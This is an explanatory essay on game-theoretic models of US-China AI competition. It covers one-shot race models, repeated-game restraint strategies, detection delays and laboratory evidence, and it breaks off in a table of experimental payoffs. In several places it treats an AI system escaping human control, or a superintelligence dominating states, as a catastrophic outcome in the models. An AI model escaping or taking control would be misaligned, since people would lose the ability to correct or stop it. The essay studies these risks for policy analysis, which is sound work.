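# One-shot AI races and repeated great-power rivalry: can future dealings sustain safety restraint between states?

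## Two ways to describe AI competition between states

Several governments, above all those of the United States and China, want their countries to have the most capable artificial intelligence, for economic, military and political reasons. People usually call this competition a race, which implies that it ends when someone crosses a finish line first. Most writers place that finish line at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, or at some still stronger system.

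Rivalry between great powers usually has no finish line. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for more than four decades, and after each crisis or treaty both governments had to plan for the next one. The United States and China now bargain over tariffs, chips and military contacts, and they expect to continue after the next AI model comes out.

Specialists have not settled on a meaning for the word "race". *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, is a collection of papers from the RAND research organisation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Its editors did not ask contributors to share a definition, and they cite an article listing five separate AI races between the United States and China alone.

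Advice about AI safety depends on which description fits. If the competition is a single race, a government that slows down for safety may lose something it can never win back, and its rival will have no later chance to reciprocate. The sensible advice is then to win, or to find some outside force that binds both sides at once. If the rivalry continues, a government can slow down this year on the understanding that its rival does the same, and speed up again next year if the rival cheats.

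### The basic game

Game theory gives both descriptions an exact form. A game has players, a set of choices for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Here the players are states, which is a simplification because companies build most of the leading AI systems. Patell and Guest (2026) defend this simplification in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They argue that governments can buy what companies make and may draw closer to those companies in future, and that foreign rivals may assume a close link whether or not one exists. They cite research showing that Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the Google-owned lab DeepMind, by treating the lab's abilities as an extension of American state power.

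Each state can restrain itself or race. Safety restraint means accepting slower AI development or deployment to lower the risk of accident, misuse or loss of control. One form is pacing, or limiting capability to what safety work can support. Racing means developing at full speed. The table gives one set of payoffs, with State A's number first in each cell.

| | State B restrains | State B races |
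|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have traditional names. A state that races while the other holds back gets the temptation payoff, 5. Two states that both hold back get the reward, 3 each. Two that both race get the punishment, 1 each. A state that holds back alone gets the sucker's payoff, 0. The units mean nothing in themselves; what matters for a single play is the order. (For repeated play there is one further condition, that two rewards add up to more than one temptation plus one sucker's payoff. Here that is 6 against 5, so the two states do better by both holding back than by taking turns to exploit each other.)

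In a one-shot game, the states play only once, so no later move can reward or punish what either does. If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Mutual racing is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

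The table's payoffs are a contestable assumption about AI. The temptation payoff is 5 only if the state that races ahead avoids a disastrous accident. If racing alone carries an even chance of an accident that destroys the whole prize, its expected payoff drops from 5 to 2.5. With the other payoffs unchanged, racing against a restrained rival then yields less than restraint, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium even in a one-shot game. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium too, because a state that holds back alone still gets 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and its difficulty is trust, because each side would hold back if it were sure the other would. A government's view of the accident risk can therefore determine whether it thinks it is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma is the harder case for restraint, so it is the better test of whether future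 dealings can help.

In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round and can react to what the other did before. The payoffs in the table stay the same, but a state now has to compare streams of payoffs over time, so it has to weigh future payoffs against present ones. It does this with the discount factor, usually written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth today. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now, and the same payoff one round later is worth 2.43. An endless run of 3s starting today is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is 30. With δ = 0.5, the same run is worth only 6.

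A government's discount factor may be low because it is impatient, as when an election or succession is near, or because it doubts there will be a next round. Political scientists call the weight that expected later dealings have in a present choice the "shadow of the future". In a one-shot game, that weight is zero.

### What restraint costs, and who carries the risk

A state that restrains itself gives up time, and with it revenue, military uses and some of its first-mover advantage, which is the difference in payoff between getting a technology first and getting it second. How much of its lead it loses depends on what its rival can do in the meantime. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) press this point on advocates of pacing. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data,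 and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and, above all, distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. If the American part is large, a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, and the United States would lose less by restraining itself than today's gap suggests. If it is small, China would catch up at its own speed.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, written by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds and published in December 2026, describes the AI company Anthropic and many advocates of strict technology controls as holding that the United States can pace its own AI development only if China slows down in parallel, and that chip controls are the way to bring this about. Under this approach, the United States would restrain itself while forcing China to slow down, so it would not need Beijing's goodwill or a later round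 in which Beijing might return a favour.

A state that does not restrain itself keeps the gains but exposes other countries to the risk. An AI-designed pathogen, a runaway cyberweapon or a system that escapes human control could do as much harm abroad as at home, both in the rival country and in countries that have no AI industry and took no part in the decision. The table does not include these uninvolved countries. A racing state that counts only its own losses will accept more danger than it would if it were accountable for everyone's. This is the main reason to expect too little restraint from governments acting separately.

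The collection by Kreps and colleagues includes opposing views on whether speed makes the competition dangerous. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that fierce rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that these shortcuts do more damage as the systems become more capable. The political scientist Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge what their rivals have and intend. On her view, a faster and more open race could be safer. If she is right, mutual restraint may prolong the most dangerous period, and the reward of 3 in the table is too high. The argument for restraint depends on Brundage's view, at least for accidents and misuse.

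### Decisive strategic advantage

A repeated game needs a next round, but some people expect AI to end the game by giving one state a decisive strategic advantage. This is a lead large enough for that state to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Patell and Guest use a similar definition, under which the leading state can indefinitely secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power.

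Under this definition, a decisive advantage must be both far-reaching and lasting, and an ordinary lead is neither. A state whose models are a year ahead has only a first-mover advantage. Even the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which began in 1945, ended with the first Soviet test in 1949. If a lead is temporary, the rival can respond later, so the rivalry continues. Once a state has a decisive advantage, the loser can still act, but nothing it does changes what the winner gets.

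Whether AI can give any state such a position is in dispute, partly because rivals with nuclear weapons could still retaliate. But a government that wrongly believes the next few years will settle the competition has the same reasons to abandon restraint and race as one that believes it correctly.

### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States leads China in AI, but the size of the lead depends on the measure. Since 2023, every model at the top of the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In spring 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. The gap looks smaller in test scores. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported a 2.7% gap between the two countries' best models.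 These figures need not conflict, since a few points on a test can take months to gain. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

The American lead is wider in computing power. Rhodium Group estimates that in 2027 the United States will have six or seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use at home and abroad, and about 12 times as much if Washington enforces strict controls. Those controls already matter to Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

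The US and Chinese governments describe their aims differently. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying he wants to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins". Two weeks later, he gave that lead as a reason not to cooperate: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Chinese leaders, in an account carried by ABC News, call for faster development and technological self-reliance, but also for control of the risks and a global framework for governing AI. At talks in Shenzhen in November, President Xi Jinping said the technology should stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

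Trump's phrase describes a one-shot game, whereas self-reliance is a goal for a long contest. But the Trump administration talks about AI as a contest that somebody wins while dealing with China as a country it will have to face repeatedly. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) from May, Trump and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". They have met three times since the spring, and a fourth meeting is due in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Public statements are weak evidence of what either government expects in private, so this record does not rule out either description.

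### The claims in dispute

Three claims connect these concepts to policy, and each of them could be false.

The most familiar argument is that repetition supports restraint. States that expect to meet again can each make their future restraint conditional on the other's restraint today. A state tempted to defect must then weigh the temptation payoff from a single round against the long-run rewards of mutual restraint. Whether those rewards are enough to deter it depends on the payoffs, the discount factor and how well each side can see what the other is doing.

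A related claim is that reputation supports restraint. Allies and neutral countries, as well as the rival, judge from a state's conduct whether to trust it. Patell and Guest describe two ways reputation could support American promises about AI. A record of restraint may make a new promise easier to believe, and a state that values its reputation has something to lose by breaking its word.

One objection to both is that the expectation of a decisive strategic advantage undermines them. Patell and Guest observe that states usually hold one another to account through repeated dealings, which presupposes that the others will have later chances to respond. A state that expects to escape any response could build trust by behaving well for years, then break its promises once it is far enough ahead. Its rival can anticipate this and may then see little reason to hold back in the meantime. How much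 of the case for restraint survives depends on how likely each government thinks such an advantage is, how soon it expects one, and which state it expects to gain it.

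## Models in which the race ends when one side wins

Most formal models of an AI race treat it as one-shot. Each model needs an ending rule that specifies which event stops the game and what each side then gets.

### The highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that many later writers start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

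A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The game ends when one side builds the first AI, so nobody can respond to how the winner behaved. Because the losers never finish their own systems, only the winner's precautions affect the risk.

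Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. These values are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would gain by overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6.

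The same paper has formulas for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. (The authors thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the second position, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.) With μ = 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
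|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. A team that learns it is weak takes risks it would otherwise avoid, and a leader that learns the runner-up is close lowers its safety level to stay ahead. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity. At e = 0.5, knowing everyone's is slightly safer.

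Extra teams raise the risk because a team's shortcuts endanger its own prize only when it wins. With five evenly matched teams, each team wins one time in five, so each has less reason to be careful. Extra teams don't raise the risk when teams know only their own capability and winning depends much more on capability than on risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

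Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering the risk by building trust between nations, merging projects and agreeing to take more precautions than the equilibrium would produce, but nothing in their model could enforce such an agreement. The model is what Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, call a static game, meaning that developers decide once and for all.

### Luck, waiting and catching up

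In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, replace this rule with a contest in which a better performance only improves a team's odds of winning. Their term "decisiveness" means how surely a small lead in performance turns into victory. It does not measure how much the winner takes.

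They find that, for most settings, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones, because cutting corners on safety raises the chance of winning by more. The warning about information holds only in an extreme setting, where a small lead wins almost surely. There, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In a noisier race, public knowledge is often safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the corner-cutting of states that learn they are close. Secrecy is therefore a poor general policy for safety. Model rankings changed quickly during 2026, which suggests that the contest has been noisy so far, although the last step to AGI could be different.

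Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that the losers' systems are harmless. Under plausible settings of their model, the race becomes more dangerous as overall safety depends more on the loser's precautions. This happens because losers tend to be the weaker developers, which cut more corners, and because each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the race can run for many periods. Two states slowly move up through three levels of knowledge about a risky technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The weaker version is less likely to win but also less likely to cause a disaster, and a state at the highest level of knowledge runs no risk at all. The game ends when one state wins or a disaster occurs.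 The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both −1, where e is again enmity and is less than 1.

A win ends the game, so it also removes the danger that the rival will cause a disaster later. A state facing a reckless rival may therefore take more risk itself to finish first.

Making the technology safer can make disaster more likely. In one of the paper's examples, with e = 0.3 and one state ahead, both states always deploy their most capable version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard holds back. Above 20%, the leader can hold back too, and the states use the safer version if they draw level. Cutting the danger of each attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the chance that the race ends in disaster.

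Whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on the laggard. If enmity is high and even the laggard's inferior technology has a fair chance of working, the laggard takes safety risks to try to win. Catching up then makes it more careful, because it can get the same performance at less risk. A laggard that is too weak to win, or that can tolerate losing, waits instead, and the risk rises as it catches up.

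A race can last many periods without being a repeated game. Stafford and colleagues consider only strategies that depend on what the two states currently know about the technology, so neither state can reward its rival for waiting earlier or punish it for gambling. They leave strategies that depend on past conduct to future work, and their results therefore cannot show whether the threat of a later response would make the states more cautious.

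### A test for the prisoner's dilemma

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is the clearest treatment of the choice between restraint and racing. In its model, two countries each choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace (restraint) and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk (racing). Exactly one country develops AGI and receives payoff A, while the other receives payoff B.

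If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the restrained country's chance falls to x, which is less than 0.5. If either races, both suffer a shared harm c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

Suppose the rival restrains itself. Restraint then gives a country 0.5A + 0.5B, and racing gives it (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other, racing is better when

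(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by the first-mover advantage. The right side is the danger that racing creates.

Now suppose the rival races. Both countries then bear c whatever this one does. Restraint gives this country xA + (1 − x)B − c, and racing gives it 0.5A + 0.5B − c. Because c cancels, the gain from racing is (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive. Racing is therefore the best reply to racing in this model, however large c is.

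If A − B = 100 and x = 0.3, racing against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, a gain worth 0.2 × 100 = 20. This passes the test when c = 10, so racing is better whatever the rival does, but fails it when c = 30. The table shows one country's payoffs when A is 120 and B is 20.

| Outcome for one country | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival restrains | 80 | 60 |
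| Both restrain | 70 | 70 |
| Both race | 60 | 40 |
| It restrains, the rival races | 40 | 20 |

At c = 10 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries do better under mutual restraint (70) than under mutual racing (60), but each can get 80 by racing alone. At c = 30, racing alone brings only 60, so neither country has a reason to abandon mutual restraint. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a country that stopped alone would fall from 40 to 20. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the structure of a stag hunt. They conclude that governments would then need ways to verify each other's actions, since each will race if it believes its rival is racing.

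The test also depends on how much speed a state gains by cutting corners. If x were 0.45, racing alone would be worth only 5, and a loss of 10 would be enough to make restraint an equilibrium.

Two of the model's assumptions matter a good deal. Both countries agree on the size of c, whereas real governments may read the same evidence differently. And c is the same whether one country races or both do. If a second racer added another 25 to the cost, joining the race would gain a country 20 and lose it 25, and holding back would become the better reply to a racing rival. Abraham and colleagues name both assumptions as ones to relax. (They also analyse a version with many rounds, any of which may bring AGI.)

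### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result. In this model two states are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. The prize is worth V. The AGI is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state D. Deploying first costs I, and the follower receives a share S of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are:

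- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following.

Suppose the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case the leader gains a prize worth 50 and the follower gets nothing. Otherwise, a disaster reduces each side's payoff by 400. Deployment reduces the leader's payoff by 8 in either case. The leader's expected payoff is then 40 − 80 − 8, or −48, and the follower's is −80, so leading is better by 32 even though the leader expects a loss. If the disaster is ten times as bad, the expected payoffs become −768 and −800, and leading is still better by 32.

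Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which a state would deploy first despite expecting a loss. If a disaster's damage is set at 400, the region runs from a prize of 10 to a prize of 110. If the damage is 4,000, it runs from 10 to 1,010. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which deployment is ruinous without deterring deployment.

Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that refrains from a first strike expects to survive. In Tan's version of a nuclear standoff, π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, and waiting is worth about zero, so the loss D counts only against attacking. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only for a prize of at least 110, or 1,010 if the loss from war were ten times as large. Greater destruction makes an attack less attractive, as long as the victim can strike back.

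Tan assumes that the loser of an AGI race has no second strike, because the winner would dominate it in every field. Retaliation that hurt only the leader would break the symmetry in the same way as one of Tan's remedies, a liability that falls only on the state that deploys an unsafe system.

Tan's argument depends even more on treating the rival's acceleration as the default, rather than as a choice that one's own restraint could affect. RAND's model contains the same step, since c also drops out when the rival is racing. But if neither state deploys, neither suffers the disaster. In the example above, a state that was sure its rival would keep waiting would also wait, because deploying would leave it 48 worse off. So the model describes what happens once trust has gone, but it cannot show that trust was impossible.

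The size of the disaster, D, also affects the comparison if each government believes its own system would be safer than its rival's. A larger disaster then gives each more reason to deploy first. With D at 400, a state that thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance sees an additional benefit of 40 from deploying first. Both governments can hold this belief at the same time.

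Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower gets half, leading brings no advantage and neither side has a reason to hurry. Tan suggests a treaty that redistributes the gains afterwards, but the winner would have to honour it when, by assumption, nobody could force it to. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to use its strength. Tan treats S as a fixed number in the payoffs, so this problem does not arise in the model.

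### When losing control is bad enough to stop a race

The answer changes if restraint by both states can prevent the disaster. Suppose a state compares racing alone with a world in which nobody builds the technology, which it values at zero. If losing control would be 19 times as bad for the state as winning would be good, a 5% chance of losing control cancels the expected gain from winning. This holds even if the disaster harms the winner no more than anyone else, as long as mutual restraint would have prevented it.

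*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If control of the AI is lost, both states lose C, which can exceed the whole value of winning. Racing carries a 15% chance of losing control, based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing carries no such risk, but it lowers a state's chance of winning against a rival that races.

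For two equally capable states, with W = 1 and little technological uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale), the model gives two thresholds for C. Above about 1.6, each state prefers to pause as long as the other pauses. Above about 8.9, each prefers to pause even if the other races.

The paper calls the situation below the lower threshold Preemption, in which racing is the only stable outcome. Trust, between the thresholds, is another stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, above both thresholds, each state pauses out of self-interest. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a smaller prize for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain.

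A fourth situation, Subversion, appears when one state has a clear lead. If the front-runner would win 88% of the time when both states pause, then for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6 the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, because only a gamble gives the laggard much chance of winning. The capable and frustrated laggard described by Stafford and colleagues behaves the same way.

Greater technological uncertainty also favours a pause. Doubling it to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal states to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe this variable as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In their formulas, though, one of the two states always wins, so the variable measures low decisiveness, meaning how weakly a lead in capability determines the winner.

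The thresholds are less exact than they look. The model assumes that a pause is perfectly safe and that one state still reaches superintelligence in the end, which makes pausing more attractive than it would be if some danger remained. The paper also argues that governments' estimates of C are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new safety institutes. These show growing worry about disaster, but C measures that worry relative to the value of winning, and a president who says that whoever wins AI wins puts a high value on winning too.

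Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the payoff for finishing first is much lower than governments suppose. Scholars of international relations describe the present system as anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive advantage could turn it into a hierarchy with itself at the top. But if the superintelligence escaped control, the AI would hold that position, and the state that built it would be subject to it like everyone else. The authors also argue that a race may let a rival overtake or may set off a war. They judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint might provoke it into doing so.

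This argument does not refute Tan's, because Tan's leader already counts the full damage from losing control and deploys anyway. The two sides differ over how a rival would respond to restraint. The prospect of damage gives a state a reason to stop if its restraint makes the rival's more likely, but not if the rival will deploy regardless, because the damage is then the same either way. They also predict different effects from a limited AI accident that frightened both governments. Tan expects it to change little unless it leads to new rules on liability or on sharing the prize. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a large enough rise in the perceived damage would by itself make a moratorium stable.

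### Everything after the finish

Each of these models has a single number that sets how much worse losing safely is than winning. A side loses safely when its rival wins the race without a disaster.

| Model | Number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | e | How much a team minds a rival's success |
| Stafford and colleagues | e | What the loser loses when there is no disaster |
| Abraham and colleagues | A − B | The first-mover advantage |
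| Tan | S | The follower's share of the prize |
| Roussel and colleagues | W | The winner's advantage |

The payoff for winning has to cover everything that happens between the states after the race, including whether the loser catches up, whether the winner coerces it or trades with it, and which side other countries take. Abraham and colleagues explicitly define their payoff, A, as the expected present value of all the benefits of being first, including those from spreading and adopting the technology.

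Different expectations about that later period can change the game. The RAND example with c = 10 was a prisoner's dilemma. But if both governments expect the loser to catch up within a few years, the first-mover advantage might be 40 instead of 100. Racing alone would then be worth only 8, too little to outweigh the danger, and mutual restraint would be an equilibrium.

But a fixed number cannot represent a response that depends on how the winner behaved. A losing state might tolerate a rival that had kept to an agreed pace, but impose sanctions on one that had broken the agreement. In the RAND example, a country gains 10 by breaking away when c = 10, and it then wins 70% of the time. If sanctions later reduced a winning cheat's payoff by 15, its expected loss from them would be 10.5, which is more than it gains by breaking away. This would remove the incentive to cheat, but only if the loser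 could still impose the sanctions.

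## How repeated dealings can sustain restraint

The simplest way for a state to make its restraint depend on its rival's is grim trigger, the strategy of restraining until the other side races once and then racing for ever. Suppose State B follows it, and State A is deciding whether to race. Let T, R and P stand for the temptation, reward and punishment payoffs. If A keeps restraining, it gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If A races, it gets T now and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as racing when

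δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what A gains in the round when it cheats. The denominator is that gain plus what A loses in each later round. With the payoffs used so far (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), the condition is δ ≥ 2/4, or 0.5.

| Discount factor | A's total from restraint | A's total from racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.67 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

The bar of 0.5 is low, but it depends on how bad a state considers mutual racing. A government that shares Sarah Kreps's view that a faster race could be safer might value mutual racing at 2.5 instead of 1. The threat of a race would then deter it less, and the bar would rise to 0.8.

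B can carry out its threat without hurting itself, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. After a breach, though, both states would do better by forgiving it and starting again. If A expects to be forgiven, the threat deters it much less.

A milder strategy is tit-for-tat, which starts with restraint and then copies whatever the other side did in the previous round. It lets the states recover from a breach but punishes cheating less. Against tit-for-tat, A can race in one round, restrain in the next to end the retaliation, and then race again, for payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady restraint matches or beats this pattern only if the discount factor is at least 2/3.

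### Slow detection

So far B has seen A's cheating after one round. Suppose instead that B needs k rounds to find out and respond. A then collects the temptation payoff k times before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is still 0.5, but now the discount factor multiplied by itself k times has to reach it.

| Rounds before B responds | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
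|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

The number of rounds is partly arbitrary, since the same year can count as one round or as four. Deterrence depends on how much a government discounts the future over the whole time that its cheating stays hidden. A government that values next year's payoffs at 80% of this year's would be deterred if its cheating were discovered within about three years. A government that values them at 60% would be deterred only if its cheating were discovered within about 16 months.

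If secret progress accumulates, these figures make restraint look easier to sustain than it is. The formula assumes that once B catches a cheating state, that state gets only the punishment payoff and carries over nothing from its hidden rounds. But a state that secretly developed AI at full speed for a year would keep that year's progress after its rival found out.

### Many possible outcomes

Grim trigger illustrates a more general result called the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium for every combination of average payoffs that they could produce together and that gives each of them more than it could secure alone.

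In the table of payoffs, a state can always guarantee itself at least 1 by racing. Mutual restraint gives each state 3, so patient states can sustain it. But they can also sustain a lopsided arrangement in which B always restrains itself and A races in every third round. A then averages about 3.7 and B averages 2, which is better for B than a permanent race. Each government would prefer the lopsided arrangement that favours it, so even two patient states have something to bargain over.

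Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, however patient the states are, because neither gains by holding back if it expects the other to race whatever happens. The folk theorem therefore shows that restraint is possible between patient rivals, but not that it is likely. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each believes about the other, and the theorem doesn't explain how those beliefs form.

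### From game theory to states

In the 1980s, political scientists used these ideas to explain why states sometimes cooperate although no authority stands above them. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) argued for tit-for-tat, which ties a player's conduct today to the benefits it can expect tomorrow. A year later, the journal *World Politics* published a symposium that tested such ideas on arms races, trade wars and debt crises. Its opening essay, Kenneth Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, named three things that affect the chances of cooperation: the payoffs, the shadow of the future and the number of players.

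Oye's first advice is to check whether the two sides have a common interest. If both governments prefer an arms race to arms control, they are in what he calls deadlock, and repeated dealings will not help. An American president who expects to win an AI race and thinks the danger is small may be in deadlock with China even if neither side distrusts the other.

For a situation to count as repeated, states must expect to keep dealing with each other. Oye thinks this condition is easy to meet in international politics, with the possible exception of global nuclear war. The payoffs must also stay much the same from one round to the next, which he thinks is quite restrictive. Military budgets usually meet this second condition, because a rise in spending this year leaves both sides with similar choices next year. A surprise attack violates it if attackers have the advantage, because the attack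 changes what both sides can do afterwards.

A year of racing to develop AI is like a rise in the military budget if it brings somewhat better models that the rival can match later. It is closer to a surprise attack if it brings systems that speed up all later research, since that changes the next round's payoffs.

Reciprocity also requires governments to recognise defection, and Oye points out that they can disagree about what counts as defection. The United States and the Soviet Union held very different views of what would violate détente, the relaxation of tensions they agreed on in the 1970s. With AI, one government might regard a very large training run as racing while the other calls it safety research.

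Governments also need enough control at home to change course when the rival does. Arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even when doing so would reciprocate a rival's restraint. AI companies that have invested heavily in data centres have similar reasons to resist a slowdown. Once a slowdown was in place, safety advocates might resist lifting it, even as punishment for a rival's breach.

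In the symposium's closing essay, Axelrod and Robert Keohane listed four conditions that make the shadow of the future effective: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about what others do, and quick feedback when their conduct changes. The last two correspond to a small k in the formula above.

Governments can improve some of these conditions by defining violations in writing and agreeing on inspections. They can also divide a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side has much to gain by cheating at any point. Oye gives the example of exchanging $30 billion for a billion barrels of oil, which is safer as a series of deliveries and payments than as a single transaction. Similarly, two states could agree to slow AI development for a month at a time and renew the agreement after each inspection.

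States can also deter one-time cheating by threatening to retaliate on an issue where they deal repeatedly. For example, a government that feared a single damaging devaluation by another country could threaten to retaliate in trade. Threats to raise tariffs or restrict access to chips could similarly deter a state from cheating on AI, provided that it would still need trade with its rival afterward.

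Restraint is harder to sustain among more countries, because there are more governments to watch and a greater chance that one of them is impatient or badly organised. It is also harder to punish only the country that broke the agreement. If the United States responded to one country's breach by racing again, it would punish every country that had kept the agreement.

### What people do in repeated games

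Experiments can test whether people respond to the prospect of future dealings as the theory predicts. Nobody can play an endless game in a laboratory, so experimenters end the game after a random number of rounds. If the game has a 3/4 chance of continuing after each round, a player should act as if the discount factor were 0.75.

Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, used this method with students who played a prisoner's dilemma anonymously through computers. After each round, one of the students rolled a four-sided die to decide whether the game continued. No two students played more than one game together, and they earned cash for their points. They cooperated 9% of the time in one-shot games and 38% of the time when the chance of another round was 3/4.

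People might cooperate more in longer games for reasons other than the threat of punishment. To check this, Dal Bó also ran games with a fixed number of rounds, equal to the average length of the random-length games. In theory, players who know which round is last will never cooperate. Both cheat in the last round because neither can be punished afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The students' behaviour moved in this direction. In the final round of the fixed-length games they cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games, and from the first round they cooperated less than in random-length games of the same expected length.

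Dal Bó's sharpest test used two slightly different sets of payoffs.

| | Temptation | Reward | Punishment | Sucker's payoff | Lowest δ for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 100 | 65 | 35 | 10 | 0.54 |
| Game 2 | 100 | 75 | 45 | 10 | 0.45 |

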